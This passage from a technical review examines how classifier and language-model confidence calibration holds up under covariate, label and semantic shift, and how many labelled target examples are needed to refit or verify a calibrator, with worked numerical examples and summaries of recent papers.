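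A later test was less favourable. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, used Office-Home, a set of object images in four styles: art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. The networks had trained on labelled images in one style and unlabelled images in another, which was the target. For one training method, the calibration error averaged 31.3% over nine pairs of styles without calibration and 16.7% with ordinary temperature scaling. Two calibrators based on importance weighting did worse than temperature scaling, at 24.4% and 22.1%. (Penso used a version of ECE whose bins hold equal numbers of predictions.)

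Penso's explanation is that the weights favoured the wrong examples. In one clip-art task, the network was about as accurate on the ID images most similar to the target as on the least similar ones, but much less accurate on the target itself. Giving the similar images more weight therefore didn't reveal the drop.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) lists four possible reasons why estimated weights fail even though the formula is exact: a change in the relation between input and label, target inputs with no ID counterpart, wrong density ratios, and errors from small samples or regularisation. Clip art probably has few counterparts among photographs, so the second reason may apply to Penso's results. One remedy for unstable weights is to raise them to a power below 1. A power of one half would turn the weights 0.375 and 3.5 into 0.61 and 1.87. According to *Handling covariate shift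 by model averaging* (2026), this remedy reduces variance but corrects less of the shift, and the best power depends on unknown features of the problem.

Penso's alternative starts from an estimate of overall accuracy on the target. If a classifier is right on 90% of ID inputs and the estimate for the target is 60%, the method multiplies the ID accuracy in every confidence bin by two thirds. It then chooses the temperature that best matches confidence on the target inputs to these reduced accuracies. This lowered the average error on Office-Home to 7.9%, while a temperature fitted on target labels gave 5.2%.

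To estimate overall accuracy, Penso mostly used a method that alters labelled ID images in 50 ways, measures how accuracy falls as the altered images get further from the originals, and extends that relation to the target. On Office-Home, the estimates were off by 3.3 points on average. The distance is the same in both hospital worlds, so the method would give both the same estimate, which would be much further off in one of them. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* acknowledges a similar limit, since its label-free correction is only as reliable as the accuracy estimate it uses.

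### Estimating class frequencies under label shift

Under label shift, the target inputs are a mixture of the same classes in unknown proportions, and unlabelled inputs can reveal those proportions.

Take the network that learned from equal numbers of cats and dogs, and leave horses aside. On held-out ID photographs, it answers "dog" for 90% of dogs and 20% of cats. At the kennel, it answers "dog" for 83% of unlabelled photographs. If the share of dogs there is $\pi$, then

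$$0.9\pi + 0.2(1-\pi) = 0.83,$$

so $\pi$ is 0.9. Nobody had to label a kennel photograph to find this out. The weight for dogs is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and the weight for cats is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

The weights also give the calibration error at the kennel. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, estimate how often class $k$ is the true class among target inputs in a bin $B$ of similar predictions:

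$$\hat{P}_t(Y=k \mid B) = \hat{\omega}_k \times \frac{\text{share of ID examples that are of class } k \text{ and in } B}{\text{share of target inputs in } B},$$

where $\hat{\omega}_k$ is the estimated weight of class $k$. The numerator comes from labelled ID data and the denominator from unlabelled target data. Dogs that the network calls "dog" make up 45% of the ID photographs, so at the kennel a "dog" answer is right 1.8 × 0.45/0.83 = 97.6% of the time.

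| Answer | Share of ID answers | Right on ID photographs | Share of kennel answers | Right at the kennel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 55% | 81.8% | 83% | 97.6% |
| Cat | 45% | 88.9% | 17% | 47.1% |

Suppose the network's confidence is 0.818 whenever it answers "dog" and 0.889 whenever it answers "cat", which makes it perfectly calibrated on ID photographs. At the kennel, its accuracy rises from 85% to 89%, but its ECE also rises, from 0 to 20%.

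Popordanoska and colleagues tested their estimator on photographs whose class frequencies they had changed, and on tumour images from different hospitals, written reviews and wildlife photographs. The estimates were reliable across networks of different depths and improved when the researchers supplied the true class weights.

In Pampari and Ermon's experiments, true class weights corrected confidence almost as well as target labels did. They trained a network on two CIFAR-10 classes in a ratio of 1 to 4 and tested it on a ratio of 4 to 1. They call this covariate shift, but only the class frequencies change, so it is label shift. Temperature scaling gave an ECE of 12.4% when fitted on ID data, 3.0% with the true class weights and 2.7% with target labels.

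These methods require that the target has no new classes and that the network's answers differ enough between classes to reveal their proportions. If the network answered "dog" for half of all dogs and half of all cats, it would answer "dog" half the time for any mixture of the two. A mismatch in the list of classes can also go unnoticed. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) studied groups of patients whose tumours had been classified by different standards. One class could not occur under the target's standard. None of the tested procedures recovered this from the data, so the researchers had to get it from the patient groups' documentation.

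### Can the data show which assumption holds?

The kennel's photographs are consistent with both covariate shift and label shift. Suppose every photograph is either dog-like or cat-like, and the network answers "dog" or "cat" accordingly. The unlabelled data then show only that 83% of the kennel's photographs are dog-like, up from 55%.

Under label shift, dog-like photographs show dogs 97.6% of the time and the ECE is 20%. Under covariate shift, they still show dogs 81.8% of the time, and cat-like ones still show cats 88.9% of the time. The network's confidences are then exactly right, so its ECE is zero, and its accuracy is 83%. A developer who corrected for label shift when the actual change was covariate shift would make a calibrated classifier miscalibrated.

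Garg and colleagues give a similar example, in which the inputs of each class follow a bell curve. They prove that the two assumptions imply different error rates for any classifier, so no method can be right under both.

Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out label shift. If the network classified 95% of a large number of kennel photographs as dogs, a change in the proportions of cats and dogs couldn't explain the result, because the network classified only 90% of the dogs in the original data as dogs. Unlabelled data can't rule out covariate shift in this way, because covariate shift allows any change in the inputs.

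Evidence for an assumption therefore has to come from knowing how the data arose. An outbreak of pneumonia makes the disease more common without changing its symptoms, which is a reason to expect label shift. A new scanner changes the images but not the patients, which is a reason to expect covariate shift. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) recommends stating the assumed relation before deployment and checking labelled target examples if none is credible.

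### A bound that uses mostly ID data

Oh, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, derived an upper bound on OOD calibration error whose main terms require only ID data. It concerns covariate shift with two classes. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that a classifier gives to class 1, and $h_0(x)$ the probability from an ideal calibrated predictor. The error on a distribution $D$ is the average squared difference, $\varepsilon_D(h) = \mathbb{E}_D[(h(x)-h_0(x))^2]$. An intermediate version of the bound states that, with high probability,

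$$\varepsilon_{\text{OOD}}(h) \le \hat{\varepsilon}_{\text{ID}}(h) + d_{\mathcal{H}}(\text{OOD}, \text{ID}) + \Delta + O\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N}\left(\log\tfrac{1}{\delta} + v\log\tfrac{N}{v}\right)}\right).$$

The terms on the right are:

- $\hat{\varepsilon}_{\text{ID}}(h)$, the error measured on $N$ ID examples.
- $d_{\mathcal{H}}$, a distance between the two distributions. Take any two classifiers in the permitted family $\mathcal{H}$ and measure the average squared difference between their outputs, on ID inputs and on OOD inputs. The distance is the largest possible gap between those two averages.
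- $\Delta$, the smallest sum of ID and OOD error that any one classifier in the family can achieve.
- A sampling term, which shrinks as $N$ grows. Here $v$ measures how flexible the family is, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails.

Measuring the distance requires OOD inputs, so Oh and colleagues replace it with a larger quantity, $d/\sigma_{\min}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of their correlation matrix on ID data. $\sigma_{\min}$ is close to zero when some features are nearly redundant. If fur and grass always appear together in the ID photographs, a classifier that relies on fur and one that relies on grass agree on those photographs but may disagree elsewhere.

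Replacing labels with unlabelled target data requires strong assumptions. Each feature must have the same distribution in the ID and OOD data, so that only the combinations of features change. Every pair of features must follow a two-dimensional normal distribution, and the classifier's output must be a sum of functions of single features. The OOD error must also exceed the ID error.

Even when all of this holds, the bound gives no numerical guarantee. The singular values of a correlation matrix average 1, so the smallest is at most 1 and $d/\sigma_{\min}$ is at least $d$. With 512 features, the right side is at least 512, but the error on the left cannot exceed 1. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the bound seems quite loose with so many features.

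The term $\Delta$ also depends on the relation between OOD inputs and labels, so ID data is not enough to calculate it. The bound limits the squared distance to one ideal predictor rather than ECE. Good ID calibration and varied features therefore don't guarantee good calibration on shifted inputs.

The bound did suggest a useful training method. Oh and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, on ImageNet. They added one penalty to make the features less redundant and another to improve ID calibration. The average ECE over five shifted test sets was 7.9%, compared with 18.4% for a similar method without the penalties, or 12.2% when that method was temperature-scaled. Fitting a temperature on ID data raised the new method's average ECE on the shifted sets to 9.3%. Only these experiments support the method, because the bound doesn't rule out any result.

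### What unlabelled inputs can show

Unlabelled target inputs are direct evidence of whether the inputs have changed. Garg and colleagues note that detecting such a change is possible in theory, though difficult, and that researchers have done it in practice. Pampari and Ermon's discriminator also works as a detector of change. If it separates ID inputs from target inputs no better than chance, it has found no change, and every weight is close to 1.

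A change in a whole batch can be easier to detect than a change in one input. If the share of night photographs rises from 20% to 70%, a few hundred unlabelled photographs are enough to detect the change, even though no single night photograph is unfamiliar. Detecting individual outliers from ID data alone requires assumptions about the outliers, as the work on learnability showed.

In the hospital example, who is ill affects the classifier's calibration error but not which scans are unfamiliar, so a detector that flags the shadowed scans has the same AUROC in both worlds.

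Some methods lower confidence when inputs seem unfamiliar. Doula compares the classifier's uncertainty on real target inputs with its uncertainty on the converted, labelled ones. If the target inputs look harder, the method makes its prediction sets larger. For example, if the permitted error rate is 10% and the measured mismatch is 4 percentage points, it calibrates for an error rate of 6%. The guarantee then depends on the assumption that the measured mismatch is at least about as large as the mismatch involving the true labels, which can't be observed.

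Chan, Alaa and colleagues (2020), in *Unlabelled Data Improves Bayesian Uncertainty Calibration under Covariate Shift*, train a network to be more uncertain about target inputs that are rare in the labelled data. Their example is predicting deaths from prostate cancer in a country whose privacy rules make labels unavailable. They report better uncertainty estimates under covariate shift. This improvement is plausible when errors are more common on patients unlike those in the labelled data.

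On the hospital's scans, such a method would lower confidence on the 400 shadowed images whether the shadow is a sign of disease or an artefact, but lowering it is correct only if the shadow is a sign of disease. A reliable diagnosis for one of those patients would show which it is, because the classifier is right on all 400 or on none. Under most real shifts, a classifier is right on some unfamiliar inputs and wrong on others, so one label is not enough.

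## How many labelled target examples are enough?

Checking a calibrator usually takes far more labelled target examples than fitting one. Fitting on about 50 randomly chosen examples can remove most of a large, uniform overconfidence, but confirming that confidence matches accuracy at every confidence level can take thousands.

### Fitting one temperature

Fitting a temperature takes few labels, as the two-class classifier whose logits always differ by 4 shows. After ordinary temperature scaling, its confidence is 0.90, but it is right on only 70% of shifted inputs. If the developer labels $n$ random shifted inputs and refits the temperature, the new confidence equals the classifier's accuracy on those $n$ inputs. Its standard error is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/n}$, or 6.5 percentage points for 50 labels. With 50 labels, the new confidence differs from the true accuracy by about 5 points on average,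 compared with 20 points before refitting.

Whether 50 labels are enough depends on how large the calibration error was before refitting. Suppose accuracy had fallen only to 87%. The old confidence of 0.90 is then 3 points too high, but a temperature fitted on 50 labels leaves an average error of almost 4 points, so refitting makes calibration slightly worse. The developer needs about 80 labels to bring the average error after refitting down to 3 points.

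### Checking takes more labels

The simplest check compares overall accuracy with average confidence. Estimating accuracy to within 5 points at 95% confidence takes

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 385$$

labels in the worst case, when accuracy is 50%. At an accuracy of 90%, it takes about 139. But, like an ECE with a single bin, this check can miss errors that cancel.

Estimating accuracy to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, in each of 15 equally full bins takes about 5,800 labels, 15 times as many as a single estimate. Each bin's estimate still has a 5% chance of being off by more than 5 points, so the chance that at least one of the 15 is off by that much is about 54%. Getting all 15 within 5 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 13,000 labels.

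The labels used to check calibration must also be different from those used to fit it. In the two-class example, the refitted confidence always equals the accuracy on the 50 fitting labels, so the ECE on those labels is zero even if the confidence is 10 points off on new inputs.

### Why a perfect calibrator can have a large measured ECE

Suppose a bin holds two predictions with a confidence of 0.5, and each independently has a 50% chance of being right, so the confidences are perfectly calibrated. Half the time, both predictions are right or both are wrong, so the bin's accuracy is 1 or 0 and the gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.5. Otherwise, one is right and the gap is zero, which makes the average gap 0.25. Chance errors in either direction produce positive gaps, so averaging over more bins doesn't cancel them.

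In a larger bin with $n_m$ predictions at confidence $p$, a perfect calibrator has an average gap of about $0.8\sqrt{p(1-p)/n_m}$. The table shows the ECE to expect from a perfect calibrator if all its confidences are near 0.8 and every bin has the same number of predictions.

| Labels | ECE with 1 bin | ECE with 15 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2.6% | 10% |
| 1,500 | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| 15,000 | 0.3% | 1.0% |

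With 1,500 labels and 15 bins, a measured ECE of 3% is therefore no evidence of miscalibration. A developer can simulate the ECE that a perfectly calibrated classifier would get on any test set by treating each confidence as the true probability of a right answer, randomly marking answers right or wrong with those probabilities, computing the ECE, and repeating the process.

Kängsepp and colleagues subtract the bias using a method from Kumar and colleagues (2019). For squared gaps, the correction in each bin is $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})/(n_m-1)$, where $\bar{y}$ is the bin's observed accuracy and $n_m$ is its number of predictions. In the bin with two predictions, the squared gap is 0.25 and the correction is 0 if both are right or both are wrong. If only one is right, the squared gap is 0 and the correction is 0.25. The corrected values are therefore 0.25 and −0.25, equally often, and they average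 zero, the true value.

Kängsepp and colleagues also prove that computing a binned ECE amounts to fitting a function to the test labels, with one free height per bin. Using too many bins causes overfitting, so they suggest choosing the number of bins by cross-validation. In their experiments, Platt scaling or isotonic regression fitted to the test data usually came closer than bin averages to the true relation between confidence and accuracy.

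### What a more flexible calibrator costs

A calibrator that sorts predictions into $B$ bins estimates each bin's accuracy from about $n/B$ labels, so the squared error from sampling grows like $B/n$. Using fewer bins reduces this error but erases differences between predictions in the same bin. If accuracy changes smoothly with confidence, the squared error from erasing those differences shrinks like $1/B^2$. The total error shrinks fastest, like $n^{-2/3}$, when $B$ grows like $n^{1/3}$. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) derives these rates for bins that hold equal numbers of examples. Ignoring constants, 1,000 labels are enough for about ten bins, and 50 for about four.

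Kumar and colleagues reduce the number of labels needed by scaling before binning, a hybrid that Berta and colleagues include in their benchmark. It first fits Platt scaling, which has two parameters, and then replaces each fitted output with the average fitted output in its bin. Ordinary binning needs a number of labels that grows like $B/\varepsilon^2$ for an error of $\varepsilon$. For the hybrid, the number grows like $1/\varepsilon^2 + B$, because it uses all the labels to fit one curve and otherwise needs only enough examples to fill the bins. With 15 bins and an error of 0.05, that is roughly 415 labels instead of 6,000, again ignoring constants. This reduction assumes that an S-shaped curve fits the data. If it doesn't, some error remains however many labels the developer collects.

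A developer can save more labels by keeping the old calibrator and learning only what has changed. *Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels* (Li and Yang, 2026) studies a system that gives probabilities for many yes-or-no questions, with $n$ labels for each. A "question" can also be a subpopulation, such as one hospital's patients. Error is the excess Brier score over the ideal correction. Learning a whole non-decreasing correction from one question's labels leaves an error of order $n^{-2/3}$. If the questions' corrections differ only by a constant, and there are enough questions to learn the shared part well, the error is of order $1/n$. For 50 labels, those rates are 0.074 and 0.020.

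They also prove that if the corrections differ by less than about $1/\sqrt{n}$, ignoring the differences achieves the best possible rate. This agrees with the two-class example, where 50 labels were too few to fix a 3-point error. However, their theory assumes that the system's outputs have the same distribution for every question, and many shifts change that distribution. It also bounds only the average error over questions, so the error for one hospital could still be large.

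For label shift, *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* proposes adjusting an existing calibrator with a few target labels, and finds that this takes significantly fewer labels than fitting a new one from scratch.

Suppose the developer labels 50 of the kennel's photographs, of which 90% should show dogs. The standard error of that share is 4.2 percentage points. Combining the share with the network's known error rates on ID photographs gives the accuracy of "dog" answers with a standard error of about 1 point, and of "cat" answers with one of about 12. Estimating the two accuracies directly from the 50 photographs would give standard errors of about 2 and 17 points, because only eight or nine of the answers would be "cat". Under label shift, the developer can also estimate the class frequencies from unlabelled photographs, as the last section explained, but labels can help to test that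 assumption.

Guaranteeing coverage for each class requires still more labels. With fewer than nine labelled examples of a class, a standard conformal method can guarantee 90% coverage for that class only by including it in every prediction set. Avoiding this for a thousand classes takes at least 9,000 labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* distinguishes this kind of minimum from the larger number of labels needed to set accurate thresholds.

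### Do 50 labels recover most calibration?

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a survey of fast decision models, credits Li and Yang with demonstrating that as few as 50 labelled target examples recover most calibration quality. Its reference list gives their paper a different title and different author initials, but the entry leads to the theoretical paper described above.

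That paper doesn't report such a result. Its calibration experiments are simulations with artificial data and between 8 and 256 labels per question. Roitman also advises collecting 50 to 200 labels, which "typically recovers 80–90% of the calibration gap", but cites no source for those percentages. An earlier method with a similar name, few-shot recalibration (Li, Khandelwal and Guu, 2024), doesn't support the claim either, because the few examples it uses from each new slice of data are unlabelled.

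Öhman and Koufakou (2026) provide better evidence in *Fear Is Not Always Fear*. They trained classifiers to detect five emotions in Reddit comments, film subtitles or social media posts, then applied each classifier to the other two kinds of text. This combines covariate shift and label shift, and the annotators of the three collections may also have used labels such as "surprise" differently.

The table shows how much worse the Brier score was than that of a classifier trained on the target collection. The first column of figures averages all 30 combinations of emotion, source and target. An intercept adds one number to every logit, and Platt scaling fits two numbers.

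| Correction fitted on target labels | All transfers | Social media to Reddit | Subtitles to social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.112 | 0.172 | 0.191 |
| Intercept | 0.031 | 0.008 | 0.081 |
| Platt scaling | 0.029 | 0.008 | 0.080 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.047 |

Fitting one number removed about 72% of the excess error, and fitting a second removed little more. Isotonic regression helped most on social media posts, although it was fitted on only 115 labelled posts. But the researchers also applied it to the classifier trained on the target. If isotonic regression overfitted the 115 posts, it may have harmed that classifier too, which would make the difference between the two classifiers look smaller.

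Öhman and Koufakou then repeated the intercept and Platt corrections with 25, 50 or 100 randomly chosen labelled examples. For subtitles, about 50 gave nearly the same result as all 2,810. Reddit comments required more, because most of the emotions are rare in them. If an emotion occurs in 2% of comments, a random sample of 25 has a 60% chance of containing no example of it, and a sample of 100 has a 13% chance. When the researchers made sure that each sample included comments with and without the emotion, 25 labels were nearly enough, but a developer can't ensure this without already knowing some of the labels.

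For social media posts, more labelled examples hardly helped. This was partly because the transferred classifiers ranked texts differently from classifiers trained on target data, and calibrating with an increasing function cannot correct a ranking. Across all the transfers, the transferred classifiers lost 55% of the target-trained classifiers' ability to separate texts with an emotion from texts without it.

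When the ranking is poor, a developer may prefer to train a new classifier, but this usually takes more labels than recalibration. *MedJev* (2026) tested a model that predicts hospital outcomes without local training, using between 25 and 1,000 labels. Recalibration improved the model's probabilities with relatively few labels. Newly trained classifiers needed about 100 to 1,000 labels to match the model's AUROC on four outcomes, and did not match it on deaths in hospital with any number of labels tested.

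### What eight labelled videos repaired

Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026), in *Have I Seen Enough?*, report one of the most extreme calibration failures under shift. They fitted a probe, a simple classifier, to a video-language model's internal activations to estimate the probability that a section of video contains the evidence needed to answer a question. They then applied the probe, unchanged, to an external benchmark, OVO-Bench.

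The probe still ranked the sections fairly well, with an AUROC of 74.8%, but its probabilities averaged 0.94 when only 13% of the sections contained the evidence. Its ECE of 0.81 equals the difference between those two figures, so the probabilities were too high throughout, and a single offset should remove most of the error.

At the original threshold, the probe was right on 13.8% of sections. Ben-Ami and colleagues kept the probe and adjusted only the threshold, using an offset fitted on eight labelled videos from the benchmark. Accuracy rose to 86.5%, but always answering "no evidence yet" would have scored 86.9%. They don't report the ECE after the adjustment, so the experiment doesn't show how well eight videos calibrate the probabilities.

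The test was repeated in 12 settings. In seven, evidence was much rarer than in the balanced data used to build the probe. The old threshold was 23 points less accurate than the best possible one, and resetting it with eight labelled videos closed 93% of that gap. In the other five, half the sections contained evidence, and the old threshold was within 0.8 points of the best. Resetting it in these settings reduced accuracy, probably because the error from such a small sample was larger than the error it was meant to correct.

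### Setting and testing a detector's threshold

A developer can set a detector's threshold with ID inputs alone but needs outliers to measure how many the detector catches. If the developer sets the threshold to pass 95% of 1,000 held-out ID inputs, the share of new ID inputs that pass has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05/1000}$, or about 0.7 percentage points. The held-out inputs don't need class labels.

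If a detector catches 80% of outliers, testing it on 100 outliers estimates that rate with a standard error of 4 percentage points. Those outliers should resemble the ones that occur in use. If 1% of target inputs are outliers, someone has to look through about 10,000 random inputs to find 100. Checking only the inputs that the detector flags is quicker and shows how many are false alarms, but not how many outliers the detector missed.

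### Which examples should the developer label?

Random sampling is the safest way to choose which examples to label, because accuracy on a random sample is an unbiased estimate of accuracy in use. Labelling the inputs on which the classifier is least confident can mislead a developer about calibration. That method is common for choosing training examples, since the classifier probably gets more of those inputs wrong.

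Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 photographs. On 8,000 its confidence is 0.95 and it is right 90% of the time. On the other 2,000 its confidence is 0.60 and it is right 60% of the time. If the developer labels only photographs from the second group, the classifier looks perfectly calibrated, but its ECE over all 10,000 is 4% because it is overconfident on the first group.

Choosing which examples to label by some other sign of difficulty can bias the estimate even among predictions with the same confidence. Suppose a second network disagrees with the classifier on 800 of the 8,000 confident photographs, and the classifier is right on 400 of those. A developer who labels only the disagreements would conclude that predictions at 0.95 are right 50% of the time, instead of 90%. A calibrator fitted on those labels would lower confidence far too much, like one fitted on Zou and colleagues'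 artificially hard calibration sets.

The developer can correct the bias by also sampling from the remaining photographs and weighting each group by its true size. Here the classifier is right on 94.4% of the confident photographs where the networks agree, so the weighted estimate is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 94.4% = 90%. The developer should also use these weights in the loss when fitting a calibrator. Weighting can't correct for a group that the developer didn't sample at all.

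Over-sampling uncertain predictions doesn't necessarily make the overall estimate more precise. In the example with 10,000 photographs, labelling 100 at random gives an accuracy estimate with a standard error of 3.7 points, and so does labelling 50 from each confidence group and weighting the results correctly. The second plan reduces the standard error for the less confident group from 11 points to 7, which helps if the developer has to decide whether the classifier should answer at a confidence of 0.60.

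Labels from the same source are also less informative than the same number of independent labels. OVO-Bench has about 93 scored sections per video, so eight videos provide roughly 745 labels, but sections of the same video tend to be similar. If the outcomes of two sections from the same video have a correlation of 0.1, an estimate of overall accuracy from the 745 labels is only about as precise as one from 73 independent labels. For the same number of labels, using a few sections from each of many videos would give a more precise estimate than using every section from eight.

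## Do the same requirements hold for language models?

A language model that answers questions has no fixed list of classes, but each answer is either right or wrong, and calibration uses these as the two classes. The confidence can come from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens (words or parts of words) of its answer, or from a number the model outputs as text, such as "90%". A developer can also ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree, or train a probe on the model's internal activations, as Ben-Ami and colleagues did for videos.

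The same kinds of shift also occur with language models. If a developer calibrates a model on trivia and people then ask it about chemistry, or ask harder trivia questions, the change resembles covariate shift, because every question still has a right answer, which the model may or may not give. An unanswerable question, such as "In which year did Napoleon land in Australia?", resembles semantic shift, because every year is a wrong answer. But unlike a classifier that has to pick cat, dog or horse, a language model can correctly reply that Napoleon never went there.

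Detection and calibration should therefore each need the same kind of data for language models as for images. Any year is wrong for the Napoleon question, so nobody has to check the model's answer, but someone has to mark this particular model's answers to the chemistry questions. The evidence comes mostly from small or older models, so the errors may be larger or smaller in the strongest models of late 2026.

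### Calibrating on one subject and answering on another

Developers often use language models as judges to grade other models' answers. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, an audit from September 2026, tested whether a calibrator fitted on one kind of question still works when a judge grades another kind. It used 13 judges and eight domains, including maths problems, computer code and summaries. Each judge stated the probability that an answer was right.

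For a single probability, temperature scaling divides the log-odds by the temperature. A high temperature moves 0.9 towards 0.5 but never past it, so temperature scaling can't correct a judge that gives 0.9 to answers that are right 20% of the time. Platt scaling can, because it also adds an offset.

The table covers the main experiment, with eight judges and 448 transfers between domains. The Brier score here is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so a negative change is an improvement.

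| Calibrator | Labels for fitting | Change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 24 from one other domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling | 24 from one other domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling, corrected for label shift | 24 from one other domain | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature scaling | All seven other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the target | −0.171 | 9% |
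| Platt scaling | 16 from the target | −0.136 | 12% |

Sixteen target labels gave the best result. The paper's abstract compares 9% of transfers made worse with 34%, but those figures come from different calibrators as well as different data. With temperature scaling throughout, target labels reduced the share only from 13% to 9%, and the 95% intervals (2% to 26%, and 0% to 24%) overlap almost completely. Target labels helped more with Platt scaling, probably because its offset depends directly on how many answers are right.

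The raw scores had an ECE of 39%, and even the best calibrator only reduced it to 25%. Much of the remaining error may be noise, because each test set had 24 questions in four bins, and a perfectly calibrated judge would get an ECE of roughly 13% to 16% by chance.

The audit also found that importance weighting failed on these transfers because the two domains overlapped too little. A classifier that used only the wording of the questions told the domains apart with a median AUROC of 100%. It was trained on just 40 questions and may have memorised some of them, but maths problems and computer code do look very different. Although the shift was easy to detect, weighting did not improve the probabilities, and the Brier score stayed at 0.362.

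Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, found that temperatures also transfer badly between sets of general-knowledge questions. For Llama 3.1-8B, a temperature fitted on one set and applied to another gave an ECE 8.9 points higher, on average, than a temperature obtained on the second set itself. They attribute this to differences in the model's accuracy between the sets, which is again the problem of difficulty.

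The transferred temperatures "fail" only in comparison with temperatures fitted and tested on the same set. Those left an average ECE of about 6%, so the transferred ones left about 15%, compared with 38% without calibration.

### What a gap in accuracy can show

A developer might treat a drop in accuracy on the new subject as a sign that the old calibrator no longer works. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* proves how far this is justified. Let $\pi_s$ and $\pi_t$ be the shares of right answers in the old and new domains, and $\mu_s$ and $\mu_t$ the calibrator's average output in each. If $\pi_s = \mu_s$, then

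$$\text{calibration error in the new domain} \ge |\pi_t - \pi_s| - |\mu_t - \mu_s|.$$

If accuracy falls from 80% to 50% while average confidence falls only from 0.80 to 0.75, the calibration error is at least 25 percentage points. If average confidence also falls to 0.50, this lower bound is zero, and the averages don't show whether the model is calibrated.

A small gap doesn't show that the calibration error is small either. Suppose a judge scores half the answers 0.25 and half 0.75, and is perfectly calibrated in its original domain, so 50% of the answers are right. In one new domain, nothing changes. In another, the answers scored 0.25 are right 75% of the time and those scored 0.75 are right 25% of the time. The share of right answers is 50% in all three domains, so both gaps are zero, but the calibration error is zero in the first new domain and 50 points in the second.

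In the experiments, the gap only weakly predicted how much Platt scaling would help or harm. The correlation was 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55), and it fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. Computing the gap from the same labels as the outcome would have raised the first correlation to 0.44, making the gap look much more useful than it is. The judge's raw Brier score on 16 target examples was a better predictor.

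The audit also turned the bound into a statistical test that rejects a calibrator when the bound implies an error above 10 points. With 1,024 labels per domain, the test caught only 13% of the calibrators whose error was that high. With 16 labels, it rejected none. Measuring the gap requires target labels anyway, and those labels are more useful for fitting a temperature.

### Learning confidence from mathematics

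Correctness data from one subject can help on others. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained models to state better confidences using 30,000 maths problems with numerical answers. The model states one confidence before it reasons and another after it answers. The target for the first is the share of the model's attempts at that problem that are right. The target for the second is 1 if the answer in that attempt is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model solves a problem in six of eight attempts, the first target is 0.75 every time, while the second is 1 six times and 0 twice.

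They then tested the second confidence on GPQA (difficult science questions), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (short factual questions that these models nearly always get wrong). The comparison models were trained on the same maths problems but rewarded only for right answers. The 7B and 30B models have 7 and 30 billion parameters.

| Test | Accuracy, 7B | ECE, answers only | ECE, CALIBER | Accuracy, 30B | ECE, answers only | ECE, CALIBER |
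|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 78.0% | 21.1% | 2.8% | 81.7% | 16.2% | 2.2% |
| GPQA | 38.2% | 60.9% | 9.3% | 58.0% | 40.0% | 2.5% |
| TriviaQA | 63.0% | 31.7% | 8.2% | 57.0% | 41.8% | 11.1% |
| SimpleQA | 5.0% | 78.9% | 29.6% | 4.9% | 94.2% | 39.9% |

These are large improvements on subjects that contributed no training labels, but SimpleQA shows their limit. If nearly all of the remaining error there is overconfidence, the models' average confidence was about 35% and 45% on questions they got right 5% of the time. They solved about 80% of the held-out maths problems, so they were probably trained little on subjects where they almost always fail.

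A low ECE on a new subject may also mean only that the model's average confidence is close to its accuracy. On GPQA, the 7B model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 58.5%, compared with 80.6% on maths.

Swapping the two training targets mattered most outside mathematics. When Finlay and colleagues did this, the 7B model's ECE fell only slightly on maths, from 2.8% to 2.4%, but rose from 29.6% to 52.9% on SimpleQA, so a test on maths alone would have favoured the worse method.

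### Which assumptions replace target labels?

Accuracy can't be estimated from unlabelled inputs without an assumption about the distribution shift. Several methods for language models therefore use evidence from a second model, or from the model's own behaviour, on the assumption that this evidence correlates with correctness.

*Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a second, reference model is calibrated. In the paper's example, the first model predicts whether an investment will double. It gives a 10% chance in half of all cases and a 70% chance in the other half, while the reference model always predicts 50%. The first model's predictions average 40%, so the two models can't both be calibrated. The method makes the smallest change to the first model's predictions that removes the contradiction, which here gives 20% and 80%.

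Kong and colleagues prove that a guaranteed improvement is possible exactly when no pattern of outcomes would make both models calibrated. In the example, if the reference is right, the squared error falls by 0.01 whatever happens to the investments. But the guarantee doesn't cover ECE. If investments in both halves double 50% of the time, the ECE is 30% both before and after the correction. If the reference is wrong and only 40% of investments double, the correction raises the squared error by 0.01.

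Their references were base models, which have only learned to predict text. They used these to correct the confidence of versions post-trained to follow instructions, which are usually more accurate but overconfident. On a multiple-choice test, the ECE fell from 12.7% to 3.5% for Qwen3-8B and from 16.6% to 2.2% for Ministral-3-8B. For Llama 3.1-8B it fell only from 25.3% to 13.4%, although its base model was the best calibrated of the three, with an ECE of 2.1%. That base model gave many low confidences, which left little information to transfer, so calibration alone doesn't make a reference useful. The calibration and test questions came from the same benchmark, so these results don't show whether a reference stays calibrated under a shift.

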